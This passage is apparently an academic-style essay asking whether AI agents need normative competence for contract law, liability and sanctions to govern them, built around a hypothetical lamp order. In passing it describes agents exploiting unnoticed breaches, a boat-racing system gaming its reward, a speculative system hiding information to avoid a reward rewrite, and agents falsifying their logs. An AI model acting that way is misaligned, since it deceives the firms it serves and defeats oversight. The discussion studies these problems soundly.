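# Whether AI agents need normative competence for legal institutions to govern them

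## The question and the concepts it rests on

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a general instruction, plans how to carry it out and then acts with little supervision, by buying goods, making contracts or running software. Courts, contract law and liability rules developed around people and firms. They leave a great deal unwritten and work because people fill the gaps from a shared sense of what is acceptable. Normative competence is this ability to work out, from a community's conduct and institutions, which acts it will penalize, and to adjust accordingly. Whether AI agents need it before law can govern them is an open question in law, economics and computer science. It is equally unsettled whether requiring it amounts to requiring agents that are already partly aligned with human purposes. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, developed much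 of the vocabulary with her co-authors, so works in this field that agree often share an author.

### An order for lamps

In a hypothetical case, a retailer's AI agent orders 1,000 lamps from a supplier's AI agent at $20 each. The contract fixes the price and the delivery date. The supplier's agent then finds a cheaper component that would save $3 a lamp. The component runs hotter than the original, and the contract doesn't mention components or heat.

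The retailer and the supplier are the operators, the firms that deploy the agents to act for them. A developer is the company that built the model an agent runs on, and it may not know of either firm.

A human sales manager in the place of the supplier's agent would very likely keep the old component, or call the retailer and ask, even though the contract does not forbid the change. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) discusses a close parallel, taken from earlier work on AI accidents. A robot earns a reward for each box it moves across a room. When a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward covers only boxes. A human worker who is paid per box, under terms that also don't mention vases, walks around it. Since the written terms are the same, something else must explain the difference in behavior.

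It comes from the courts and customs that surround the contract. An incomplete contract does not say what each party must do in every circumstance. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because the parties cannot foresee everything, detailed terms are costly to write, and some facts are hard to prove in court. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, an example from the same paper, does not say what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Courts and custom fill such gaps with implied terms, which are obligations the parties did not write into the contract. For the lamps, a plausible implied term is that the supplier will not substitute a part that makes them worse in use.

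The sales manager can also work out what the contract does *not* imply. She doesn't owe the retailer a better lamp than $20 buys. If the cheaper component ran just as cool, she could probably use it and keep the $3,000 without offending anyone. An agent that refused every change the contract didn't mention would avoid the hot lamps but would be of little use to its operator, so blanket caution can't replace the manager's judgement.

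Her judgement rests on norms and sanctions. A norm is a shared standard, written or unwritten, and members of a group tend to sanction those who violate it. A sanction is any cost imposed for a violation. Formal sanctions come from courts and public authorities. If a lamp scorches a customer's shelf, for example, the retailer may sue for damages. Informal sanctions can come from anyone. The retailer may place its next order elsewhere, word may spread through the trade, or a colleague may tell the manager that it was a shabby thing to do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that legal scholars in the sociological tradition also count guilt and shame, while economists have mostly modelled lost business and lost reputation, a difference that matters when the offender is a machine.

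Informal sanctions are often hard to interpret. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading the Room* that silence, avoidance and exclusion seldom come with an explanation of which rule the offender broke. If the retailer's agent stops ordering lamps, the supplier has to work out whether the cause was the heat, the price or a late delivery.

Formal sanctions have a different problem because they require proof. A fact is verifiable if a party can prove it to a court or other enforcer at reasonable cost; it is not enough that both parties know it. The retailer's staff may notice that the lamps are hot to the touch, but to win in court the retailer must show which component is inside, how hot it runs, and that the contract, properly interpreted, ruled it out. If the engineer's report would cost more than the retailer could recover, the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter the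 supplier, who has only informal sanctions to fear.

Damages, lost custom and guilt may not stop the supplier's agent. The supplier pays any damages, since the agent owns nothing, so they affect the agent's choice only as far as its objective includes the supplier's losses. The same is true of lost custom, and if the agent was told to fill this order at the lowest cost, next year's order may not count at all. Nobody knows how to build an agent whose guilt could be relied on to restrain it. Each of these restraints also requires the agent to recognise that a hotter component is the sort of change people object to.

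The supplier cannot solve this by telling its agent everything that matters, for the same reason that the two firms could not write a complete contract. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes the specification of an AI system's goals as an unavoidably incomplete contract between designer and machine, so "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". The lamp order therefore involves two incomplete agreements, one between the firms and one between the supplier and its agent, and neither covers the hot component.

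The robot and the vase are only a limited guide to today's agents, however. That robot had one reward and no other information about human life. Today's agents run on large language models trained on enormous quantities of human writing, which surely includes warnings about lamps that overheat, so such an agent might well leave the component out. Familiar hazards are the easy case, though. When Wynn and colleagues made up arbitrary norms that were unlikely to appear in any training text, agents that had only a memory of past exchanges largely failed to learn them.

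### Competence, compliance and alignment

Three properties of an agent need separate names. The first is normative competence. Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, describes it as a general human ability to work out the norms of any community, at any point in history, by watching, without already having a list of them. An agent that had memorised every product-safety rule in one country might still be unable to work out the norms of another country, or of a trade whose customs nobody had written down. In the lamp case, a competent agent foresees that the retailer would object to the hotter part, and it gives up the part if it expects the objection to have any bad consequences.

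Normative compliance is the disposition to follow the norms one has recognized. Competence and compliance can each occur without the other. Suppose the supplier's agent foresees the objection, estimates that the retailer will never open a lamp to look, and ships anyway. It is competent but not compliant, and its competence makes matters worse because it can tell which violations will go unnoticed. A compliant agent that lacks competence would never knowingly break a norm, but it would also ship the hot lamps because it would not recognize that the change was wrong.

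Alignment in the full sense means sharing the goals of the operator or of society, which is a much more demanding standard. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield count an AI system as misaligned whenever it acts on a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the relevant humans. Few human suppliers would meet that standard. The sales manager who keeps the old component may care a lot about her bonus and not at all about the people who will read by these lamps, and the law has always had to deal with people like her.

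Hadfield told Patel (2025), in *Interview with Gillian Hadfield*, that the word "alignment" had narrowed to mean doing what the designer or owner intended. She contrasted this with the wider question of whether a system fits with the rules that make a society work. If a supplier would be glad of the $3,000 and prefers not to ask where it came from, his agent is perfectly aligned in the narrow sense when it ships the hot lamps, even though it doesn't fit with those rules.

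Some writers conflate these properties. MINT Research Lab, a group at Johns Hopkins that studies the moral reasoning of AI models, writes that "Alignment is normative competence in action". By competence it chiefly means the quality of a model's reasoning, that is, whether the model notices what matters, ties its reasons to features of the case, and reaches coherent judgements. That is a different skill, since a model could reason well about the ethics of lamp components and have no idea how this retailer will react. Wynn and colleagues define competence in one place as the ability to discern a community's norms, and in another as the capacity to discern and adhere to its social order. The second definition includes compliance.

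If normative competence includes adherence to norms, the claim that law needs competent agents comes close to saying that law can govern those who already obey. Separating competence from adherence means the claim could be false, and lets us ask how much compliance is needed in addition to competence. Partial alignment means competence plus enough compliance to keep an agent within the norms, whatever its other goals, even when breaking them would bring no sanction.

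### The strong and the weak form

The strong form of the thesis is that law cannot govern agents that lack normative competence. The argument is that every contract and statute has gaps, and an agent that cannot fill a gap the way its community would will sooner or later act inside one, as the supplier's agent did. On this view, however many terms the lawyers add, there will be another component that nobody thought of. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield come close to this thesis when they conjecture that any robust solution to the alignment problem will have to draw on norms from outside the reward function. Their conjecture is about alignment, however, and leaves open what a court could do with an agent that never comes to draw on those norms.

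The weak form holds that law can govern agents without normative competence, but less well or at higher cost. The retailer can write longer contracts, test each shipment and sue more often, but doing so uses up some of the gain from having agents do the trading. Kolt (2026), which applies the law and theory of agency to AI agents, gives this version some support. Incentives, monitoring and enforcement are the usual ways to control human agents, and Kolt warns that they might not work for AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions and operate at unprecedented speed and scale. But opacity and speed are separate problems from normative incompetence. An agent could read norms very well and still be fast and opaque, so part of the extra cost would remain even if developers solved the problem of competence.

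The answer depends largely on what "govern" means. Suppose a court orders the supplier to pay for the scorched shelves. That settles who bears the loss, but whether the court has governed the agent depends on whether the next order the agent handles turns out differently, and through whom. The agent may respond to the judgment itself, or the supplier may read the judgment and forbid its agent to change parts. The strong form will seem hard to believe if the second route counts as governing the agent, and nearly obvious if only the first does.

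### The answers on offer

One answer is to build agents that have normative competence. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want technical tools that would let a machine consult outside sources of norms, as the worker with the boxes does. Wynn and colleagues have experimented with adding a component to an agent dedicated to inferring what a community enforces. With this approach, the supplier's agent itself leaves the hot part out or asks about it.

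Another option is to make operators pay, whatever their agents did or did not understand. The supplier then has a reason to choose its agent carefully and check its work. Hadfield and Koh describe a rule under which any agent that makes a contract must be registered to an identified person or firm, who is then legally accountable for everything it does. Such a rule needs records, and *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield 2026) treats registration and identification regimes for autonomous agents as legal infrastructure in their own right. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), reporting on a workshop of researchers, AI companies and regulators, sketch an identifier that would work like a car's number plate. The retailer's agent would learn little from the identifier alone, but an injured party could trace it through a registry to the person or firm responsible.

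The remaining answer is to hold agents themselves accountable. Hadfield and Koh model this on the corporation, an artificial entity that can sue and be sued, and add that such an agent would need its own assets for a court to seize. Hadfield and colleagues mention two legislative versions of the idea, a bill before the Argentine Congress and a Delaware proposal of July 2026 for a new kind of entity, the "Artificial Intelligence Company". They are unsure that legal personhood is necessary, since tort, property and company law might secure accountability without it. Holding an agent accountable would also require identifying which agent is responsible. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that "Which AI Did It?" is the first question after any harm, and an unusually difficult one, because AI systems have no bodies and can copy, split and merge.

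### Why the question is practical in 2026

Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) describes this year's holiday season as the first in which shopping agents can pay for what they buy. OpenAI has launched a wallet that lets its agent buy at retailers' checkouts, and Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200. US Senator Mark Warner has introduced a bill on AI agents, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Agents also do serious damage autonomously. Hadfield and colleagues point to the recent cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

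The sums are still small. Digiday cites a forecast that agents will complete $1.44 billion of American online retail sales from end to end in 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales*, only 6% of consumers would let an agent make a purchase on its own, and 12% of merchants call themselves truly ready for such trade. These figures cover consumer shopping, not trade between two firms that each use an agent. For a shopper, a $200 cap limits the damage without requiring the agent to understand anything. The lamp order is a hundred times that size, and its problem was not the amount of money involved.

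## Why contracts and laws always leave gaps

A sentence in the lamp contract forbidding any change of component would have settled the matter in advance. The two firms can add that sentence next time, but they will leave out something else. Economists and legal scholars have studied why contracts have gaps, and how people do business despite them, for more than half a century.

### The incomplete-contracting account

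These writers compare real contracts with an ideal, the complete contingent contract, which would specify what each party must do and receive in every circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take the term from the economist Oliver Williamson (1975). Economists who followed Williamson attributed the gaps in real contracts to transaction costs. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) list these as the difficulty of foreseeing events, the cost of writing down many of them, and the cost of enforcement by a court.

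The legal scholars Stewart Macaulay, in 1963, and Ian Macneil, in 1974, helped found the study of relational contracts, in which obligations come from the surrounding relationship as well as the text. Macneil thought promises could never be a complete basis for dealing with the future, because the person who makes a promise and the person who hears it understand it differently.

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that when a contract is silent, the owner of the asset gets to decide. Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), illustrates this with a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for pure coal. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to dig and more expensive to burn, and the contract may well allow it. Because the plant has no good alternative supplier, the mine can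 charge a high price for switching to cleaner coal, which economists call hold-up. The plant could avoid this by buying the mine in advance, but the mine's manager, as an employee, would then have less reason to look for improvements. Hart and John Moore added in 1988 that the original contract can settle the balance of power in a later renegotiation through simple rules about which signed offers count.

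The cheap component, like high-ash coal, is allowed by the contract's text, saves the seller money and leaves the buyer worse off. But in Hart's models the two sides bargain over what the contract left out because both can see it, whereas the retailer cannot see inside the lamp.

### Why the parties stay silent

Gaps often arise because nobody foresaw the issue. The lamp buyers may have considered breakage and late delivery, but the cheaper component may not have existed when they signed. Hart's power plant wanted pure coal but could not say in advance which of many impurities would matter.

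Thinking and drafting also cost money. *AI and the law* (2024) models this with Quincy, who is buying a used van from Genevieve. Each contingency he adds to the contract costs more than the last, because the obvious gaps are the easiest to find. He therefore leaves the contract far from complete and accepts some risk of a later dispute. A $20,000 lamp order is also too small to justify many hours of a lawyer's time.

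Some terms would be useless even if they took no effort to write, because no court could verify whether they had been met. The retailer would like lamps that feel well made, but a judge cannot tell whether a lamp does. If neither side can prove whether a clause was met, it mostly leads to disputes.

In other cases the parties could write more and choose not to. If they expect to know more later, they may plan to renegotiate, so a three-year supply agreement might leave next year's model unspecified. The parties may also write only that the supplier must take reasonable care, and leave a judge to decide what that required after seeing how events turned out.

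Silence can also be strategic. The supplier may have known about the cheaper part when it signed and kept quiet because the retailer would otherwise have asked for a lower price or a ban. Sometimes both sides know they disagree. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, give the example of clauses about a "material adverse change" in a business, which drafters leave vague because the parties could not agree on precise terms.

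### Reward functions as contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a designer who writes a reward function for an AI system is in much the same position as someone drafting a contract. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle around the targets that gave points and never finished the race. Nobody had thought of that, just as nobody had thought of the component. The other reasons for gaps in contracts also apply to rewards. Engineering time is expensive, as lawyers' time is. Some of what people want can't be put into a reward that a system can learn from with known techniques, just as courts can't verify some contract terms. Designers also release systems intending to revise the reward later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, and that it is wrong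 to treat each one as a mistake.

The parallel is weakest for strategic silence. A supplier withholds information to get a better deal, but an AI system does not bargain over its reward. It has no interests until the designer gives it a goal, so the two should have no conflict at the start. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept this but argue that conflict arises once the system is running. If the stated reward differs from what the designer wanted, each can gain by its own measure at the other's expense. A system that predicted a rewrite of its reward might even withhold information to prevent it. They consider this last case speculative, since nobody knows whether such systems will develop.

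The economics of incentives also suggests that adding more precise terms may not fix the problem. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that a strong reward for a task that is easy to measure draws effort away from tasks that are harder to measure. Paying teachers by test scores, for example, encourages them to teach to the test. The supplier that tells its agent to minimize cost per lamp creates a similar problem, because cost is easier to measure than the retailer's goodwill.

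### The boxes and the vase

There was no vase in the room when the worker signed her contract. When one appears in her path, she walks around it because she works out that breaking it would leave her worse off. Her employer might charge her for it or dismiss her, other employers might hear about it, and she would probably feel ashamed. In legal terms, the contract already contains an implied term about the vase.

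Custom and the courts supply that term, as they do for the lamps, and she and her employer each know that the other knows this. He can therefore hire her without listing everything in the room. She can sign without worrying that he will claim the contract implies whatever he likes, because the limits on what it implies are predictable too. If he locks her out, for instance, nobody will expect her to finish the job.

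Adding "do not break things" to the reward of a robot that moves boxes would still leave gaps, because the right action depends on facts the rule omits. The robot may be able to meet a deadline only by knocking over a vase. The boxes may hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, in which case nobody cares about the vase. But the vase may also be sacred, and the patients may believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. Each of these facts can reverse the right answer, and a drafter who included them all would still miss many other exceptions. A general penalty for changing the room also fails, because moving boxes changes the room.

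Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say the worker has common sense about which actions her community will sanction. They want the machine to be able to find this out as she does. They don't propose loading one community's values into it, which they consider as impossible as writing a complete contract.

### How courts fill the gaps

A judge faced with a gap usually starts from the contract itself. In *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon*, a New York case of 1917, Otis Wood had the exclusive right to market a designer's wares and a share of the profits, but had never promised to do any marketing. Judge Cardozo inferred a promise of reasonable efforts from the exclusivity and the profit share, because without it the deal made no sense. In *The Moorcock* (1889), an English court similarly held that a wharf owner had undertaken to take reasonable care that the berth was safe, since the agreement would have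 been unworkable otherwise. An English case of 1939 added the "officious bystander" test, under which a court implies a term if both parties would have irritably replied "Oh, of course!" to a bystander who suggested it during the negotiations.

American courts can also draw on the Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of the law, which lets them supply a term that is reasonable in the circumstances. They look first at the document and what the parties would probably have agreed, and turn to community standards of fairness only if there was no agreement to find. Courts also rely on a general duty of good faith, trade usage, and default terms that apply unless the parties opt out.

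Much depends on how the order describes the lamps. If it names a model or an approved sample, a lamp with a different component may not be the lamp the retailer bought. The bystander test is harder for the retailer to pass. If someone had asked at the signing whether the supplier could fit a hotter part, the retailer would have said of course not, but the supplier might have said it depended how much hotter. Trade usage could favor the supplier if lamp makers routinely swap equivalent parts. American sales law implies a warranty that goods are fit for their ordinary use, so a lamp that scorches a shelf would breach it, and one that is only warm to the touch probably would not. An agent trying to predict the court's decision would need to weigh all of this.

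Some courts and scholars would rather not fill gaps. A Delaware judge wrote in 2014 that "Not all gaps should be filled", and the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein has argued that some merchants want strict enforcement of the written text once a dispute reaches court. Skeptics worry that a judge with no words to interpret will write in her own preferences.

Arbel and Hoffman tested the assumption behind that worry, that the rest of a contract reveals little about the missing part. They hid a negotiated term in signed contracts and asked readers to predict it. Ordinary readers were right about half the time, twice the rate of chance, and experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time. Large language models given only the remaining text were right 88% of the time. The models' accuracy fell to about 60% when the parties had chosen something unusual, and Arbel and Hoffman estimated that around two-thirds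 of the models' success came from general expectations about how such deals work.

This is good evidence that current models can infer much of what a contract implies, but weaker evidence about the hot component. The parties had thought about and written down every hidden term, and Arbel and Hoffman only argue that the result probably extends to terms nobody drafted. The readers also knew there was a gap because they were asked to fill it, whereas the supplier's agent would have to notice the gap itself while trying to save $3.

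### Gaps in the law itself

Statutes and regulations leave gaps for many of the same reasons as contracts. Legal standards such as "reasonable in the circumstances" and "good faith" are general phrases that someone has to apply.

Precise regulations leave a different kind of gap. Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2025), in *Contractibility Design*, describe US rules that sort poultry producers into three categories by how their salmonella results compare with the permitted level. One category runs from half the permitted level to the full level, so producers near the bottom and top of that range get the same category. Similarly, a safety rule that set a maximum temperature for lamps would leave open whether a supplier may replace a cool lamp with a warmer one that is still within the limit.

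The unwritten norms that people rely on when the text doesn't settle a question are general too, and a retailer and a supplier may disagree in good faith about what the trade expects. A legal system could instead rule that whatever a contract doesn't forbid is allowed, and an agent could apply that rule without knowing what people would object to. But a retailer that received hot lamps would then have no claim, and could protect itself only with a longer contract.

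### Whether AI could complete the contract

AI systems can already draft clauses and list contingencies at almost no cost, so longer contracts may soon cost very little. The main objection to the incomplete-contracting account is that this will close the gaps. Rinehart (2025) considers this objection in *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, using Corrao and colleagues' model.

In that model, a buyer offers a supplier a menu of promised actions and payments. The buyer can punish the supplier only by proving that it did something other than what it promised, and the buyer pays a cost for every pair of actions the contract distinguishes. Front-end costs come from foreseeing events and drafting the contract, and back-end costs come from gathering evidence afterward. If all the costs are back-end, the best contract distinguishes a continuum of actions, even when those costs are large. Any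 front-end cost, however small, limits the best contract to a finite number of tiers.

The reason is that as tiers get closer, the benefit of adding another shrinks faster than the cost. Suppose two neighboring tiers are a distance *t* apart and the buyer considers adding one between them. The benefit is of the order of *t*³, because the new tier fits only a few suppliers slightly better. The cost is of the order of *t*², because the contract must distinguish all the actions just above the new tier from all those just below it. Once the tiers are close enough, another one costs more than it is worth, whatever the price of drafting.

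This sounds like a proof that AI cannot complete contracts, but it is less reassuring than that. In a worked example about procurement, Corrao and colleagues show that the best number of tiers is within one of

1 + β² / (12ακ),

where κ is the front-end cost per distinction, β measures how quickly extra effort becomes more expensive for the supplier, and α how much suppliers differ in productivity. With α and β both equal to 1 and κ equal to 1/32, the best contract has four tiers. If AI cut κ to a hundredth of that, the same formula would give about 268. A contract with 268 grades of quality is still incomplete in the economists' sense, but few buyers would notice. Interestingly, the value of the work to the buyer does not appear in the formula, which may be why very large contracts can be as vague as small ones.

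A more serious limitation for this purpose is that the model puts all actions on a single scale, such as effort, which the parties already know about. Cheap drafting lets the parties divide that scale more finely, but the lamp contract had no scale for heat at all. The supplier in the model does the least it can without committing a provable breach, because the model includes no custom or conscience to restrain it. An agent with no grasp of norms would treat any real contract the same way, however many tiers it had.

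Cheap drafting largely removes the cost of writing as a reason for leaving gaps. It should also reduce oversights, and Arbel and Hoffman expect firms that run a draft through a model before signing to leave far fewer gaps by accident. But a person still has to decide what should happen in each newly discovered contingency, and a retailer with 5,000 clauses to approve will probably skim them.

Courts still can't enforce terms that no one can verify. Corrao and colleagues find that the cost of proof leaves contracts complete, but they assume that perfect evidence always has a finite price, so their finding doesn't cover facts that nobody can prove. Rinehart doubts that an AI system's data logs or explanations of its own conduct would meet legal standards of proof. He also points out that every US state restricts the drafting of legal documents by non-lawyers, though legislatures could change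 that.

Planned gaps may even become more common, because parties have less reason to settle everything in advance if their agents can renegotiate in seconds or a model can easily fill a gap when a dispute arises. Strategic silence also survives, because it never depended on the cost of writing terms. Hoffman, in *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?*, guesses that consumer contracts will become vaguer in substance and stricter about procedure. A customer's chatbot can quickly find three arguments against a clear exclusion, but it will struggle with "reasonable wear and tear", where the dispute depends on facts that the firm holds. This prediction concerns firms and their customers, and two merchants of similar size may behave differently.

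Maskin and Tirole proposed a way to complete a contract without listing contingencies, using procedures that make the parties reveal the truth afterwards. In Hart's version, the mine's manager announces her costs, and the plant may challenge the figure. If it does, she pays a large fine and may then supply coal at a price halfway between her figure and the plant's. If she supplies, she must have lied, because at her stated cost she would be losing money, and the plant collects the fine. If she declines, the plant also pays a fine. Hart knows of no contract that uses such a procedure, and he concludes that real parties are not fully rational. Software agents might come closer to the rationality the theory assumes. But Hart also notes the objection that these procedures fail when the parties' common knowledge is slightly imperfect, and in the lamp example the retailer does not know what is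 inside the lamp.

The objection also assumes that the AI system drafting the contract has something close to normative competence. To put heat on its list, the system must recognize that people would mind a hotter lamp, and it must leave out the thousands of changes that nobody would mind. But the agent that performs the contract need not have this competence. A retailer with a good drafting model could deal fairly safely with a supplier's agent that understood nothing beyond the text, as long as the list included the danger and someone could prove the breach.

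## What sanctions reach and what they miss

Even if the models that drafted the contract left out any rule about heat, the supplier's agent may still avoid the hot component because it expects a penalty for using it. Economists have a standard account of when that expectation is strong enough to deter the agent, but the account needs one addition to cover unwritten rules.

### The price of a violation

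The account comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker assumes that people commit an offense when they expect more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. On this view offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. Let g be what the violation is worth to the offender, p the chance that someone catches the offender and proves the case, and F the penalty. If the offender is risk-neutral, meaning that only the average outcome matters to it, the penalty deters the violation when

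p × F ≥ g.

The hotter component saves $3 on each of 1,000 lamps, so the gain g is $3,000. If the retailer has a one in ten chance of discovering and proving the change, a $30,000 penalty cancels the gain. This assumes the agent counts the supplier's losses as its own, which depends on how the supplier set it up.

It also supposes that the agent knows the change is a breach. That is reasonable for burglary, but the lamp contract says nothing about components, so the agent has to estimate whether anyone would class the change as a violation at all. If q is the agent's estimate, the condition becomes

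p × q × F ≥ g.

A $30,000 penalty still deters an agent that is sure the change is a breach (q = 1). An agent that puts q at 0.2 expects that penalty to cost it only $600, so deterring it would take a penalty of $150,000, seven and a half times the price of the whole order.

It helps to keep p and q separate, although p could include q, because Becker's p is the probability of conviction and a court doesn't convict people for what it regards as permitted. The two respond to different things. The retailer can raise p by opening a few lamps, whereas q rises only as the agent learns what people in the trade object to. And because q is the agent's own estimate, an agent that sees a one in five chance that the hot component is a breach will act on that estimate, even if every court in the country would call it a breach.

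The worker who walks around the vase in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example is making such an estimate, and it does not depend on kindness or shame. A worker who cared only about her pay would also need to make it, or the threat of losing pay would not affect what she did near the vase. A purely self-interested agent can learn of a written ban by reading the contract, but an unwritten norm can deter it only if it can work out what such norms require.

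### Why a larger penalty is a poor substitute

A high enough F, here anything above $150,000, will deter an agent that hardly understands the norm, but it can also deter harmless changes. Suppose the supplier's agent finds a second cheap component that also saves $3,000 but runs as cool as the original, so nobody would mind. If the agent can't tell which change people would object to, it puts q at 0.2 for both. A penalty must then exceed $150,000 to deter the agent from using either component, so any penalty that keeps out the hot one also keeps out the cool one.

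The result can be worse if the savings differ. If the harmless component saves only $2,000, a penalty of $100,000 is enough to keep it out, while keeping out the hot one still takes $150,000. With a penalty of $120,000, the agent would give up the harmless change and make the dangerous one.

An agent that reads norms well might put q at 0.9 for the hot component and 0.02 for the cool one. Any penalty between about $34,000 and just under $1.5 million would then deter the first act and permit the second. This wide range is useful because courts and legislatures seldom know what a violation was worth or how likely the offender was to get away with it. They can be wrong by a factor of ten and still deter only the first act.

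Enforcers have a reason to prefer high penalties. Catching people takes police, inspectors and judges, whereas a fine costs society almost nothing because the money changes hands. Becker shows that if offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is to catch very few and fine them heavily. He also reports evidence that real offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment, which in his theory means that they like risk. It is unclear whether AI agents like risk. Hadfield and Koh consider the evidence on how these agents make choices insufficient, and cite doubts about whether language models have stable preferences at all.

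American courts would also probably refuse to enforce a $150,000 penalty in a $20,000 contract, since they generally reject clauses that punish a breach far beyond the buyer's loss.

The supplier's agent could perhaps ask the retailer's agent about every change it considers, since two software agents can exchange messages easily. But the retailer's agent would then need to be able to read norms to know which changes to refuse. If it refused everything it couldn't assess, it would keep out the harmless component, just as a huge fine would.

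### Conduct that nobody can prove

If p, the probability of punishment, is zero, no penalty deters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give two reasons why a court may be unable to verify a fact: one party may hide it, or nobody may be able to describe it without ambiguity. Neither applies to the heat of a lamp, which a thermometer can measure. Both apply to whether the supplier's agent took reasonable trouble to find a good component, because the evidence is partly hidden in the agent's processing and "reasonable trouble" is hard to describe without ambiguity.

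Larger stakes help a little, because a higher F can raise p. If the retailer stands to collect $30,000, an engineer's report is worth buying. This works only where the evidence exists. With AI agents, much of the evidence would be their own logs, and Hadfield and Koh warn that agents might erase or falsify their records without sound record-keeping. They also suggest that agents could cheat in ways no human can detect, although other AI agents might be better at catching them. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

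People restrain themselves partly through guilt, which they can feel even if no one proves what they did. Adam Smith described it as seeing one's own conduct through the eyes of an "impartial spectator". Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think fines and lost business may be difficult to transfer to machines, and suggest building a rough counterpart to guilt instead. The machine would count a loss whenever it predicted that a human community would judge its action wrongful. Such a loss could restrain an agent even when it had no chance of being penalized. But the loss depends on the machine's prediction, so an agent that saw only a 20% chance of its action being judged wrongful would count only a fifth of it. If the penalty is $30,000 and a wrongful act has a 10% chance of being penalized, an agent certain that its act was wrongful would expect to lose $3,000. The uncertain agent would expect to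 lose only $600, so the internal loss would have to be $12,000 to make up the difference.

### Effort moves to whatever someone measures

The condition p × q × F ≥ g covers one violation at a time, so it does not show that a strong sanction for one failing can make an agent worse at avoiding others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a puzzle about home remodeling. Contracts rarely penalize delays, even though delays are common and easy to detect and often wreck the homeowner's plans.

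In their model, the contractor divides his attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and things such as courtesy and attention to detail, which she can't. He will do a certain amount of work for a fixed price without further incentive, and he divides it as she asks because he doesn't care how it is divided. If she adds even a tiny bonus for speed, he stops attending to detail altogether, because only the time he spends on speed earns him extra. If a job done with no attention to detail is worthless to her, her best contract includes no incentive for speed, even when the contractor doesn't mind risk.

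Where the two tasks compete less directly, some incentive is still worthwhile. For a risk-neutral agent, the best reward per unit of measured effort is

B₁ − s × B₂,

where B₁ is the value of another unit of effort on the measured task, B₂ the value of another unit on the unmeasured task, and s the amount of unmeasured effort that each measured unit displaces. Suppose the measured effort is worth $5 a unit, the unmeasured effort $4, and each unit of the first displaces half a unit of the second. The best reward is then $3, although the measured effort is worth $5. If the unmeasured effort were worth $12, the formula would give minus $1, and the principal would do better to discourage the measured task.

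The same problem arises when a lamp contract has a heavy penalty for late delivery but no enforceable term on build quality. The supplier's agent skips a week of testing, ships on time and pays no penalty. The penalty deters late delivery as intended, but the retailer gets worse lamps.

The theory applies less clearly to software than to people. The contractor has only so many hours, whereas an AI agent doesn't tire, and Hadfield and Koh note that designers can in principle build agents with no wish to shirk. But some goals conflict no matter who pursues them. The cheaper component runs hotter however much attention the agent gives it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see a similar conflict in self-driving cars, where arriving quickly is easier to reward than letting other drivers in. Designers may need to reward speed less than they could, so that the weaker signals about cooperation still influence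 the car.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that a principal can restrict what an agent may do when its performance is hard to assess, and can give the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another. This may be easier with software than with employees. The supplier could let one agent buy only from a list of approved parts, at the lowest price it can find, and leave decisions about new parts to a second agent or a person. The purchasing agent would then need very little normative competence, though whoever approved the parts would still need a good deal.

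### Penalties the offender cannot pay

A fine only works if the offender can pay it. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof when its assets are too small to cover what it owes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) shows that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, and so takes too little care and engages in risky activities too readily. An electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can never lose more than the $100 million.

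Limited assets matter more when the agent reads norms badly. Suppose the lamp supplier is worth $40,000. If its agent is sure that the hot component is a breach, the maximum expected loss is a tenth of $40,000, or $4,000, which is enough to deter it. At a q of 0.2, the maximum falls to $800. No penalty, however large, will deter this supplier's agent if its q is below 0.75.

The choice of liability rule also affects how much care people take. Under strict liability, injurers pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. Under a negligence rule, they pay only if they took less care than the law requires. Suppose a precaution costs $4,000 and cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 20% to 10%, so it is well worth taking. An injurer with only $30,000 expects to lose $6,000 without the precaution. Under strict liability, taking it would cost $4,000 and still leave an expected loss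 of $3,000, so the injurer does not take it. Under negligence, taking it removes the liability entirely, so the injurer spends the $4,000. Shavell proves more generally that a negligence rule can lead people to take proper care even if they could not pay for the harm they might do.

Shavell mostly assumes that everyone knows how much care the law requires. If the injurer in the example thinks there is only an even chance that a court would find it careless for skipping the precaution, its expected loss from skipping it falls to $3,000, and it no longer spends the $4,000 to take it. So negligence, the rule that works best when injurers have few assets, is also the one that depends on their interpreting an unwritten standard such as "reasonable care".

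One remedy Shavell lists is to extend liability to another party with more assets and some control over the injurer, as the law does with employers, though an AI agent's operator may also be insolvent. Another is imprisonment, which deters people who have no money to lose but has no obvious equivalent for a software agent.

### Promises that future trade enforces

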